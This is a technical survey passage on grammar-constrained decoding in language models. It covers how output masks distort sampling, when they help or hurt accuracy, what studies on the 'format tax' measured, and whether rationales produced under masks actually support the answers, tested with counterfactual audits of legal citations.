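A correction aims to reproduce the last column of the table. The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without constraints and the program discards illegal outputs. When 42% of outputs are legal, this takes 2.4 attempts on average. A strict grammar and a long text may require too many attempts to be practical.

Park and colleagues define grammar-aligned decoding as sampling from this target without such waste. Their central quantity is expected future grammaticality, $c$, which is the probability that the model would end legally if it continued freely from a given text. If the decoder could compute it, the exact rule for the next token $t$ after text $s$ would be:

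$$Q(t \mid s) \propto P(t \mid s)\cdot c(s\,t)$$

In the example, A gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. These rescale to 0.143 and 0.857. Ordinary masking uses the same formula but replaces $c$ with 1 whenever $c$ is above zero.

Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, so Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates $c$ from the outputs it generates. It starts with every $c$ at 1, as in ordinary masking. After each output, it calculates how much probability the mask removed along that path and lowers the estimates to match.

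If the first output starts with A, the estimate for A falls to 0.1, and the chance of B on the next attempt rises from 0.40 to 0.40 / (0.06 + 0.40) = 0.87. Once the method has also tried B, the chance settles at the target of 0.857. The chance of B can also move away from the target at first. If the first output starts with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 while A's stays at 1, and the chance of B drops to 0.375 before it rises to the target. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates are never too low.

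ASAp needs repeated samples for the same prompt. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that it is about as slow as rejection sampling when illegal outputs are very common. *The Parser Already Knows* replaces the repeated samples with a small correction learned from 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar. This correction depends mainly on the parser's state, so it ignores details that don't affect the parse but may affect what the model would write next.

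Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed for language models, works on many drafts at once. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe a version built on masking:

1. The program starts a number of drafts of the same output, each with a weight of 1.
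2. It extends every draft by one token, using ordinary masking.
3. It multiplies each draft's weight by $Z$, the share of probability that the mask kept at that step.
4. When the weights become too unequal, it draws a new set of drafts in proportion to them. Drafts with low weights tend to disappear, and the program copies those with high weights.
5. At the end, it picks an output in proportion to the weights.

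With 100 drafts in the example, about 60 start with A and 40 with B. After the legal ending, each A draft has a weight of 0.1 and each B draft a weight of 0.9. The totals are 6 and 36, so the chance of B is 36/42 = 0.857. The weights take almost no extra computation because the decoder already has $Z$ from the rescaling step. Step 3 can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing unfinished code on a test case. The result approaches the target as the number of drafts grows, but it may miss the target with only a few drafts.

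A distribution closer to the model's own probabilities is not always more accurate. If "A, legal ending" were the correct answer, masking would give it a probability of 0.60, while a perfect correction would give it only 0.143. Loula and colleagues report that, on four kinds of task, the methods closest to the target distribution also performed best. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports the opposite on one of its tasks, where sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts scored 0.236 and taking the most probable legal token at each step scored 0.339. The sequential Monte Carlo version also reweighted drafts with a task-specific check, so its lower score may not be due to the correction for masking.

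### Why masking the answer cannot lower expected accuracy

In the example, masking raised the chance of the correct output despite the distortion. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Let $x$ be the prompt, $R$ the reasoning that the model has already written, and $Y^*$ the correct answer, which is $T$ tokens long. The proof has four steps:

1. At every token, masking divides the probability of each legal token by $Z_t$, the total probability of all the legal tokens at that point.
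2. The probability of the whole answer is the product over its tokens. If the correct answer is legal, the mask never removes any part of it, so its new probability is the old one divided by all the $Z_t$ along its path.
3. Each $Z_t$ is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1. It must also be above zero, which means that some legal token always has to be possible.
4. Dividing by numbers no greater than 1 cannot make the result smaller:

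$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

Expected accuracy is the probability of producing $Y^*$, so masking cannot lower it. It rises whenever the mask removes a token with positive probability somewhere along the correct path. For "B, legal ending" the $Z$ values are 1 and 0.9, so expected accuracy rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40. Validity constraints can help more than format constraints because they usually exclude more tokens, which makes the $Z$ values smaller.

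The proof is about sampling, but a similar argument applies when the decoder always takes the most probable token. If the model would write the correct answer without the mask, each token in that answer is the most probable overall, so it is also the most probable legal token. Masking can therefore turn a wrong answer into a correct one but not the reverse.

The proof is simple and sound, but it depends on conditions that developers can easily break.

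**The rule must allow the correct answer.** Biagiola and colleagues studied a type checker, which checks what kinds of value a piece of code may use, running while a model writes TypeScript code. The checker did not support some legal features of the language, including the use of a name before its definition. When the best program needs such a feature, the mask blocks it and leads the model to write code that it would otherwise rarely write.

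Differences in wording can violate this condition too. Suppose a grader accepts both "Positive" and "positive", which have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and "negative" has probability 0.2. A mask that permits only lower case reduces the chance of an accepted answer from 0.80 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.60. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by counting an answer as correct only if it is in the required format, and they advise developers to write rules that permit every format they would accept.

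A test of how a constraint affects accuracy must use the same prompt with and without the constraint. Developers who turn on a JSON constraint usually also tell the model to write JSON, and that instruction may lower accuracy by itself. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the measured loss in accuracy to such instructions.

**The reasoning must be the same.** The guarantee applies only if the model reasons freely and the mask starts with the answer. This excludes a JSON object with a "reason" field before the "answer" field, because the mask is active during the reasoning. Even if that field may hold any text, JSON requires special codes for line breaks and quotation marks, which can change what the model writes. Nguyen and colleagues' general claim that masking does no harm under the same prompt and format is therefore broader than their proof.

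### Why the proof does not extend to constrained reasoning

When a model can reach the correct answer in several ways, its accuracy is an average over the reasoning it might write:

$$P(Y^* \mid x) = \sum_R P(R \mid x)\,P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

A rule on the reasoning changes how likely a model is to write each kind of reasoning, and it may remove the kind that worked best. Suppose a model writes short reasoning with probability 0.3 and long reasoning with probability 0.7, and it answers correctly 50% of the time after short reasoning and 90% of the time after long reasoning. Its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78. A rule that permits only short reasoning lowers this to 0.50.

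The constraint always allowed the correct answer. The inequality holds for the one surviving combination, short reasoning followed by the right answer, whose probability rises from 0.15 to 0.50. But long reasoning had contributed another 0.63 to accuracy and now contributes nothing, so accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.50.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the rule excludes every correct combination of reasoning and answer, accuracy is zero. If it allows only correct combinations, accuracy is perfect, but writing such a rule would usually require knowing the answer. Real rules allow some good reasoning and some bad, and can raise or lower accuracy. Even requiring the output to begin with "Let's think step by step" helped in most of their tests but lowered accuracy for one model on competition mathematics.

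### What a grammar without room to reason takes away

A rule can also exclude reasoning by permitting only the final answer. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) examines this case and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, shows that finite output grammars with no room for reasoning reduce what a model can express.

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it writes. Each layer handles all positions in parallel, so a longer input adds work to each step but doesn't add steps in sequence. A finite grammar has a longest possible output, which limits the number of runs. The film-review grammar allows at most seven runs, including one for the end-of-text token. A model with 32 layers would therefore compute at most 7 × 32 = 224 layers in sequence, however long the input is.

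Some problems need more sequential steps as the input grows. Suppose a text states, in scrambled order, that Ann passed a parcel to Ben, Ben passed it to Cara, and so on through hundreds of people, then asks who has it at the end. A model allowed to write intermediate steps can follow the chain one person at a time, but one allowed to write only the final name has to follow the whole chain within a fixed number of layers.

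Some long problems, such as counting, are within reach because they have a shortcut that works in parallel. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such shortcut exists for problems like following a chain, but they haven't proved it.

This limit is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which assumes the reasoning has already been written. A grammar that admits only answers prevents the model from writing any reasoning. This narrows the range of problems the model can solve, which a test of short and easy inputs may not reveal. The limit concerns what is possible in principle, so it gives no estimate of how many points a particular model would lose.

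The remedy is to let the model write freely before the constrained part. Nguyen and colleagues do this with two decoders. In one, the model reasons freely until it produces a certain token, which switches on the mask for the answer. In the other, the model finishes its reasoning, and a second run extracts the answer under the mask. Both keep the reasoning intact but leave it unconstrained.

### Admitting only valid deductions

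Some developers constrain a model's reasoning so that readers can trust each step. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogicGuide, which combines a language model with Peano, a program for constructing formal proofs. Given some assumptions, Peano can list every conclusion that follows in a single step.

Take the assumptions "Sam is a dog", "Every dog is a mammal" and "Every mammal is warm-blooded", with the question whether Sam is warm-blooded. The system would handle them like this:

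1. The model translates the assumptions into a formal notation and marks the objects and properties in them. A mask ensures only that the notation is well formed.
2. The model states the goal, which is to show that Sam is warm-blooded or that he is not.
3. The model writes a marker that opens an inference. Peano lists the valid conclusions, and the mask removes everything else. "Sam is a mammal" is on the list. "Sam is warm-blooded" is not, because it takes two steps.
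4. The model picks a conclusion and restates it in ordinary English. Peano adds the conclusion to what is known, so the next list includes "Sam is warm-blooded".
5. When the model has finished its inferences, it writes the answer without a mask.

The rule changes as the text grows because each choice affects what may follow. Poesia and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B, all now long outdated. The two GPT models became almost perfect on one set of logic puzzles, but LLaMA did worse with the system than without it on some tasks.

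LogicGuide certifies that every inference follows from the assumptions as the model formalised them, but the translation in step 1 may be wrong. In some problems the model left out a "not", and in others it wrote the same relation in two different ways. Such errors usually prevented it from reaching any conclusion, and it formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of its solutions. The model can also choose valid inferences that don't help it reach an answer.

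The system also does not certify the answer in step 5. When no valid inference remained, the models declined to answer in 78% of cases and otherwise gave an answer that their inferences had not established. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed differently on one deliberately unrealistic puzzle, whose assumptions implied that Sam, a snake, was also a sheep. It correctly derived this under the mask, but then rejected it as contradicting Sam's being a snake, and stopped.

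### Admitting only paths in a knowledge graph

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to facts. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as a person's name joined to a town by "place of birth". To answer a question, the system finds the people or things the question mentions and collects every path of up to two links that starts from them. It writes each path as a string of tokens and stores these strings in a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch.

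The trie works as the mask, so at each step the model may write only a token that continues at least one stored path. When the path is complete, the mask switches off and the model proposes an answer freely. The system produces ten paths with proposed answers. A second, more general model then reads them all and writes the final answer, also without a mask.

The mask limits the model to real paths but doesn't select the useful ones. With Llama-3.1-8B generating the paths, the final answers included a correct one for 28% of questions before that model had any special training, and for 93% after it was trained on the shortest paths between questions and their answers. The mask applied to both versions, so the difference came from which real paths they generated.

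Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it exists in the graph, and report that 100% of paths are faithful under the mask. The mask guarantees this result, which means that the paths are true according to the graph, not that they are faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

Luo and colleagues' own test shows that the system can answer correctly without giving a path that exists in the graph. When they removed the mask, only 48.1% of the correct answers to a set of complex questions came with a real path, yet the share of questions answered correctly was almost the same as before. On a simpler set, both figures fell. For the complex questions, real paths did little for overall accuracy, and many correct answers must have had some other basis. The 48.1% figure may be low partly because paths that use true facts missing from the graph would count as errors.

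For example, when asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, the system without the mask wrote a path that gave his place of birth as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the mask, the path ended in Mobile and the answer was again Mobile. The second rationale looks much better, but the model could evidently produce the right answer without a correct path, so the improved path doesn't prove that the model used it.

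A path that exists in the graph can also be poor evidence for an answer. To find the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, the system followed a link to his son Thomas and another from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right and both links are in the graph, but they don't show that the two are married, since people can have a child together without marrying.

### Valid text and used text

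A mask guarantees a property of the text, such as its format, the validity of a deduction or the existence of a path, but not that the model computed its answer from that text. The film-review grammar puts the label first, so the model generates "positive" before any of the quotation, and the quotation cannot have influenced the label.

If the quotation comes first, the rest of the model's output could depend on it but doesn't have to, because an output mask, unlike select-then-predict, leaves the whole review visible to the model.

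The mask can also make a rationale harder to interpret. In ordinary text, the model preferred each word of an explanation at the point where it appears, but under a strict rule some words appear only because every alternative was illegal. A polished deduction may result from Peano offering only a few valid steps, and a reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell which steps the model would have chosen freely.

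There is an exception if an external solver, rather than the model, derives the final answer from the model's formal assumptions. The answer then depends on the formal text by construction. Anyone could delete "Every dog is a mammal", run the solver again and find that it can no longer show that Sam is warm-blooded. The refusal to accept that Sam was a sheep could not have affected the answer either, because the solver would have continued. Poesia and colleagues mention that a solver could be used for their logic puzzles, but they had the model write out its own reasoning instead, partly because they wanted to use the certified steps as training examples.

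The same change would work for the knowledge graph. If a program had taken the last item on the path as the answer, the path that ended in Tampa would have produced "Tampa". The answer would have been wrong but would have agreed with its rationale, and a user who checked the path would have found the mistake.

Using a program to compute the answer from the model's text guarantees that the answer follows from the text, but doesn't explain how the model arrived at the text. Suppose the model scores each part of a film review, with −1 for the plot and +2 for the acting, and a program adds the scores and prints "positive". Changing the +2 to −2 would change the answer to "negative", so the scores faithfully describe what the program did. But the model could have decided on "positive" first and then chosen scores to match, much as a selector in select-then-predict can work out the label before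 it picks the span.

This approach also works only when a program can finish the task. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language is often too ambiguous to translate into formal logic, and they let the model answer harder exam questions without the guide. Using a program for the last step links the rationale to the answer dependably, but the developer loses the transformer's flexibility in that step.

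## Experiments on the cost of constrained decoding

The proof that masking cannot lower expected accuracy covers only a mask on the answer, with the prompt and the reasoning held fixed. But developers often tell the model to write JSON, ask it to put its reasoning in one of the fields, and apply the mask from the first token. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure which of these changes lower accuracy and by how much.

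### The dispute over the first results

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models did worse on reasoning problems when they had to reason inside a JSON object than when they reasoned in ordinary text. The models included Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair and criticised the prompts.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) later identified several errors in those prompts. In a puzzle about objects that change hands, two versions of the instructions told the model to pick one of "four choices" but listed seven. The format instructions also differed between tasks for no clear reason. The loss could still be real despite these errors.

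### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee and colleagues measured the two costs separately in April 2026. Each model answered the same questions in free text, then with a prompt that asked for a certain format, and then with that prompt and a mask that enforced the format. They call the total loss the format tax:

$$\text{format tax} = \text{score in free text} - \text{score in the required format}$$

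The experiments covered ten models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) and four tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. Six were open models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On the reasoning tasks, a correct answer counted even if the model had broken the format.

For the open models, average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the mask was also applied. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect already appeared with the prompt alone. With the fullest prompt, which included the grammar and worked examples, the average loss was 3.9 percentage points from the prompt and 1.6 from the mask.

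Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt causes most of the loss. The averages support this, but the mask mattered more in some cases than the overall figures suggest. A loss of 1.6 points on a test of 500 questions is only eight questions, which a significance test will usually miss. The table gives the change from free text in percentage points:

| Open model | All tasks and formats, prompt only | All tasks and formats, prompt and mask | Mathematics in JSON, prompt only | Mathematics in JSON, prompt and mask |
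|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

For OLMo 3 7B, the mask caused almost as much loss as the prompt. For mathematics in JSON, the mask nearly doubled the loss for Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3. One possible reason is that models often write formulas with backslashes, which have a special meaning in JSON, so the mask blocks some common commands unless the model doubles the backslash.

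The XML rule had a similar problem. It banned the signs "<" and ">" from the reasoning, so a model could not write an inequality in the usual way. On mathematics, this mask added a loss of 4 to 8 points for every open model except Nemotron. On the logic puzzles, which require those signs less often, only one of the same five models lost anything from it. Part of the measured loss from masking is therefore probably due to these particular rules.

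The prompt seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. The formatted output was shorter than the free-text output in 71% of cases, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were correct in free text were most likely to become wrong when the length changed greatly in either direction, and more than 40% did so at the extremes. The pattern was the same with and without the mask. This evidence is only suggestive, because each model answered each question once with random sampling, and some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

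Asking for LaTeX also lowered five models' scores for writing quality by about 5 to 16 points. Another language model gave these scores and might have penalized the markup itself, so Lee and colleagues removed the markup and had the text scored again. The scores hardly changed.

### Closed models, and one that collapsed

The results were different for the closed models, which users can reach only through a company's interface. GPT-5 nano, from 2025, lost an average of 5.2 points from the prompt and 8.0 with the mask. Three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average with a format prompt than in free text. Most of their improvement came from the logic puzzles, where a template with a field for reasoning may have made them work through the clues more carefully.

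The format prompt therefore doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. The companies don't publish enough detail for Lee and colleagues to tell whether these models resist its effect because of special training or general ability. All of the models are small or low-cost versions, and nobody in these studies tested a company's largest model.

GPT-5.4 nano performed very badly under the mask in every format except JSON. In mathematics, its accuracy fell by 59 points with XML and by 29 with LaTeX. It skipped the calculation and filled the required fields with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". The grammar permitted these because it checked only that the reasoning field contained some text. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues say the probable explanation is that GPT-5.4 nano's training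 in structured output concentrated on JSON.

### Matched prompts and validity constraints

Nguyen and colleagues, who supplied the proof, published their own experiments in October 2026. They used ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters to solve the problems and, in some runs, a larger open model to extract the answers, all from 2024 to 2026. They kept the prompt and expected format the same with and without the mask, and measured the effects of format and validity constraints separately.

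This table covers the task of joining the last letters of four names. The model reasoned freely, and the mask applied only to the answer:

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (2026) | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
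| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

The format constraint made almost no difference except for Qwen3.5-2B, which often broke the format without it. The validity constraint helped every model in the table. Llama 3 8B gained 17.4 points, the largest gain that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to this kind of rule. Qwen3.5-27B, which rarely made mistakes on the task, gained only 1 point, but it gained 3.9 on a harder version with eight names.

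A validity constraint gives the system information about the answer. Here the rule required exactly four letters, while the prompt contained only the instruction to join the last letters of the words, so the model without the mask had to keep track of the length itself. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a prompt that stated the length, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of masking from the benefit of knowing the length. Using the length is legitimate, since anyone can count the names in the question, but in many tasks nobody knows anything so specific about the answer in advance.

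Some of the gain also came from corrected formatting. One model worked out the right letters but wrote "H E N E", which was counted as wrong because of the spaces. The mask changed this to "hene", and in arithmetic it changed "28.00" to "28".

Constraints on the reasoning had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to open with "Let's think step by step". This changed accuracy by between −0.3 and 2.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, three models gained 1 to 2.4 points, while Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The competition has 30 problems a year, so the loss amounts to about two problems and each gain to less than one. The experiment is too small to show when such an opening helps, but it does show that a harmless-looking rule can lower accuracy.

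### Why the studies disagree about the mask

Lee and colleagues found a small average loss from the mask, while Nguyen and colleagues found gains. Their results differ mainly because the two groups scored broken formats differently.

In the October study, an answer counted as wrong if the program could not extract it. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked for JSON without a mask, and 86.7% with format and validity constraints. This increase overstates any improvement in arithmetic, because only 0.2% of the outputs without a mask could be parsed as JSON. The strict parsing rule rejected even a correct JSON object if it was inside the Markdown marks that models often put around code.

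Lee and colleagues' results show how much the choice between lenient and strict scoring matters. In their open models, the mask raised the share of outputs with a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered the share with a correct answer from 57.3% to 55.7%. If valid and invalid outputs are equally likely to be correct, the share that were both valid and correct rose from about 32% to 51%. The mask therefore lowered the score by 1.6 points under lenient scoring but would raise it by about 19 points under strict scoring.

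Even the lenient score depends on the grader. Lee and colleagues first compared mathematical answers with a program that missed correct ones written in unusual notation. When they switched to a language model judge, the average format tax on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

The two studies also differ in what the mask covered. Lee and colleagues applied it to both the answer and the reasoning, and the proof does not protect the reasoning. In the October study, validity constraints produced the largest gains when the model reasoned freely and the mask covered only the answer.

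The method of picking tokens also matters. For most of their tasks, Nguyen and colleagues had the model always take its most probable token. A mask then changes the output only when that token would break the constraint. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 75.6% on the four-name task in JSON both with and without the format constraint. Lee and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so the mask was more likely to change the output.

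Both results can therefore be correct. Strict scoring suits a developer whose software crashes on malformed JSON, and on that measure a mask is usually worth using. Lenient scoring is better for measuring how much of its problem-solving ability the model keeps, because a correct answer in the wrong format still shows that the model could solve the problem. On that measure, a mask over the reasoning lowers scores. The drop was small on average for these open models but large for some combinations of rule and task.

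### Letting the model reason first

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before any format applies. Lee and colleagues tried two methods of doing this with their open models. In the first method, the model answered in free text, then put the answer into the required format in a second request. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and made two worse. In the second method, the model wrote its thoughts in a scratchpad before the formatted answer, which improved 43 combinations and made 11 worse. The first method also recovered part of the loss in writing quality, but the scratchpad didn't.

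On the science questions, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher after the second request than in free text alone, so they must be doing more than copying the answer. They may be correcting some mistakes or putting the answer into a form that the scoring program can read.

In-Writing, introduced by Nguyen and colleagues in January, does the same job in a single run. A trigger token switches on the mask for a short JSON answer, which adds 10 to 20 tokens. They compared it with the two-step method of Tam and colleagues, in which a separate model extracts the answer from the free text. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.7% to 77.9%. The largest gain, 27 points, came with Gemma 2 9B on a set of medical diagnoses. The separate model had often failed to pick out the final answer there, so much of the gain came from better extraction rather than better diagnosis.

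A poorly chosen trigger can undo the benefit. In some runs the trigger was an opening brace, which begins JSON but can also appear in the middle of a calculation. When it did, the mask came on too early and forced the model to answer before it had finished. Given one worked example, Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% on GSM8K with the original prompt but about 86% with prompts meant to improve the format, because some of its outputs reached a brace too soon. Models with 1.7 billion parameters had the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using only the end-of-text token as the trigger, so that the mask begins where the model would have stopped.

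Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, start from a theory of why masking hurts. They measure the distortion at each step as $-\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the share of probability that the mask keeps, and add it up over the output:

$$\text{total distortion} = \sum_t -\ln Z_t$$

If the only legal token is an opening brace and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, that step adds 4.6. At a probability of 0.90, it would add 0.1. In their method, the model first writes an unconstrained draft. The program puts the draft into the prompt, and the model writes the final answer under the mask. With the solution already in the prompt, the model gives the legal tokens higher probability.

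These are the percentages of answers that were both correct and in a valid format. All the models date from 2024:

| Model | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft first | MATH-500, mask only | MATH-500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

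The draft clearly helps, and for most of these models the gains are too large to be noise. The theory is less secure, because a brace that every legal answer must begin with can add a lot to the total distortion without changing the relative probabilities of those answers. The draft also lets the model work out the problem in free text, which could explain the improvement without $Z$.

Reddy and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote over several attempts. On GSM8K, the average scores were 78% with a draft and 64% without for a single attempt, and 83% and 73% for thirteen. The advantage of drafting therefore shrank from 14 points to 10, although they claim that it widens as the number of attempts grows.

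### When the rule rejects correct answers

Reasoning first doesn't help if the rule forbids the right answer. In a small experiment in the October study, Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that permitted only these two words left accuracy almost unchanged, at 82% to 95%. When they kept the prompt but banned both words and allowed substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The substitutes were clear enough for a person, but the mask had blocked the word each model was about to write.

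In a more practical test, on computer code, Biagiola and colleagues studied the TypeScript type checker that rejects some valid programs. They generated about 100,000 programs with six models from 2023 and 2024, at three levels of randomness, and ran each program on a set of tests. The models did better without the mask in every comparison except two, where the difference was not significant. At the lowest level of randomness, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it.

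The mask is meant to ensure that the TypeScript compiler accepts the programs. It often did so for the weaker models, especially with more randomness. But with Qwen 2.5 32B, the share of programs that compiled fell from 98.1% without the mask to 90.9% with it. This drop accounts for 7.2 of the 10 points that the model lost. The other 2.8 came from programs that compiled but failed the tests.

Biagiola and colleagues trace the problem to legal features that the checker does not support, such as calling a function before its definition. Each unlikely choice that the mask forces makes the following text stranger, and some programs do not finish within the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. They attribute the lower scores to these unfinished programs, but this cannot fully explain the result for Qwen 2.5 32B, because only 3.5% of its constrained runs hit either limit.

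One repair is to fine-tune the model on code that the checker accepts. This cut the number of runs that reached the time limit by 53% to 73% and the number that ran out of tokens by 74% to 94%. The gap in solved problems narrowed and sometimes disappeared. Another repair is to make the rule complete, so that it accepts every correct program. In a separate experiment with syntax rules, a complete mask improved results by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When Biagiola and colleagues made the rule incomplete, results fell by as much as 97% compared with the complete rule.

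Fine-tuning recovers accuracy but further reduces the model's flexibility by changing its distribution over outputs. The model learns to avoid legal TypeScript that this particular checker doesn't support. That may be a good tradeoff for short functions like those in these tests, but it would be a worse one for larger programs, which often need imports and user-defined types that the checker doesn't support either.

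### Accurate answers from unconstrained reasoning

All the remedies that let the model reason first leave its reasoning unmasked. This is why they preserve accuracy, but it also limits what they offer for interpretability. The mask guarantees that the answer is a whole number or one of seven letters, but it guarantees nothing about the free-text rationale.

The example Nguyen and colleagues use to illustrate In-Writing unintentionally shows that a correct answer can follow faulty reasoning. Five dancers repeatedly swap partners, and the question is who Bob is dancing with at the end. Llama 3 8B wrote out each swap. In the second, Bob swapped partners with Eve, who was dancing with Sam, but the model wrote that Bob was now with Lola. After the last swap, it had both Bob and Claire dancing with Helga. It still gave Helga as Bob's partner, which is correct, and the mask turned this into the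 valid answer "A". No rule had checked the steps, and a user who saw only the JSON would have no sign that they were wrong.

A "reasoning" field can also mislead when the model first answers in free text and then rewrites everything as JSON. The field then holds a second version of the explanation, written when the answer was already in the prompt. The original reasoning came before the answer and could have influenced it, but finding out whether it did requires changing that reasoning and running the model again.

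## Audits that change the evidence and watch the answer

In one kind of counterfactual test, the tester alters one piece of evidence or one stated reason, keeps the rest fixed, reruns the model and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

In the film review, someone could change "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" to "The plot is thin, and the acting is dreadful". A model that relies on the remark about the acting should now answer "negative". This is a stricter test than deleting the remark, which should only lower the probability of "positive". Editing also avoids the sentence fragments that deletion can leave.

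The edit in this example can also mislead the tester. "But" no longer fits once both halves are negative, so the tester has to change that word too, and a model that labels every review containing "but" as positive might then switch for the wrong reason. The tester can check for this by changing only "but". "The plot is thin, and the acting is superb" is still a positive review, so a model that switches to "negative" here was relying on "but". An audit therefore needs some edits that should change the answer and others that should not.

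Testers can edit what the model reads or what it has written. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) proposes testing single steps in a chain of thought by replacing predicates to check whether a step depends on its stated premises. In the Sam the dog example, a tester could change "mammal" to "reptile" in one premise and see whether the next step changes accordingly.

### Changing the law in a legal question

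When a model names a statute in support of a decision, a reader may assume that the decision follows from the statute. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this assumption on seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to reason step by step, name the legal authority it relied on and finish with a verdict. For each comparison they took 30 cases, kept the facts fixed and changed the authority:

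| Benchmark | What the model decides | What changes | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether a state violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights | Article 8 (private life) becomes Article 3 (torture) | 31.0–58.6% |
| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court case belongs to a given area of law | Criminal procedure becomes economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation | One obligation becomes another | 43.3–50.0% |
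| CaseHOLD | Which of five rulings fits a gap in a court decision | The name of the earlier case becomes "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

(The last two rows cover six of the seven models.)

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor indicator of whether the verdict depends on it. But the prompt asked for an authority and the input already contained the correct one, so a model could score 100% by copying it.

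The rates of change are also hard to judge by themselves. Suppose prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. This probably violates Article 8 but not Article 3, so a model that applied the law correctly should give different verdicts for the two articles. If the state had violated neither article, the model should give the same verdict for both.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore drew another sample in which the correct answers always differ, so a perfect model would change its verdict every time. They also measured how often the verdict changed when they only reworded the question. The table gives the percentage of changed verdicts on the human-rights cases for the five models that took all the tests:

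| Model | Reworded question | Different article | Different article and different correct answer | Placeholder with no legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 33.3 | 48.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 58.6 | 53.3 | 46.4 |
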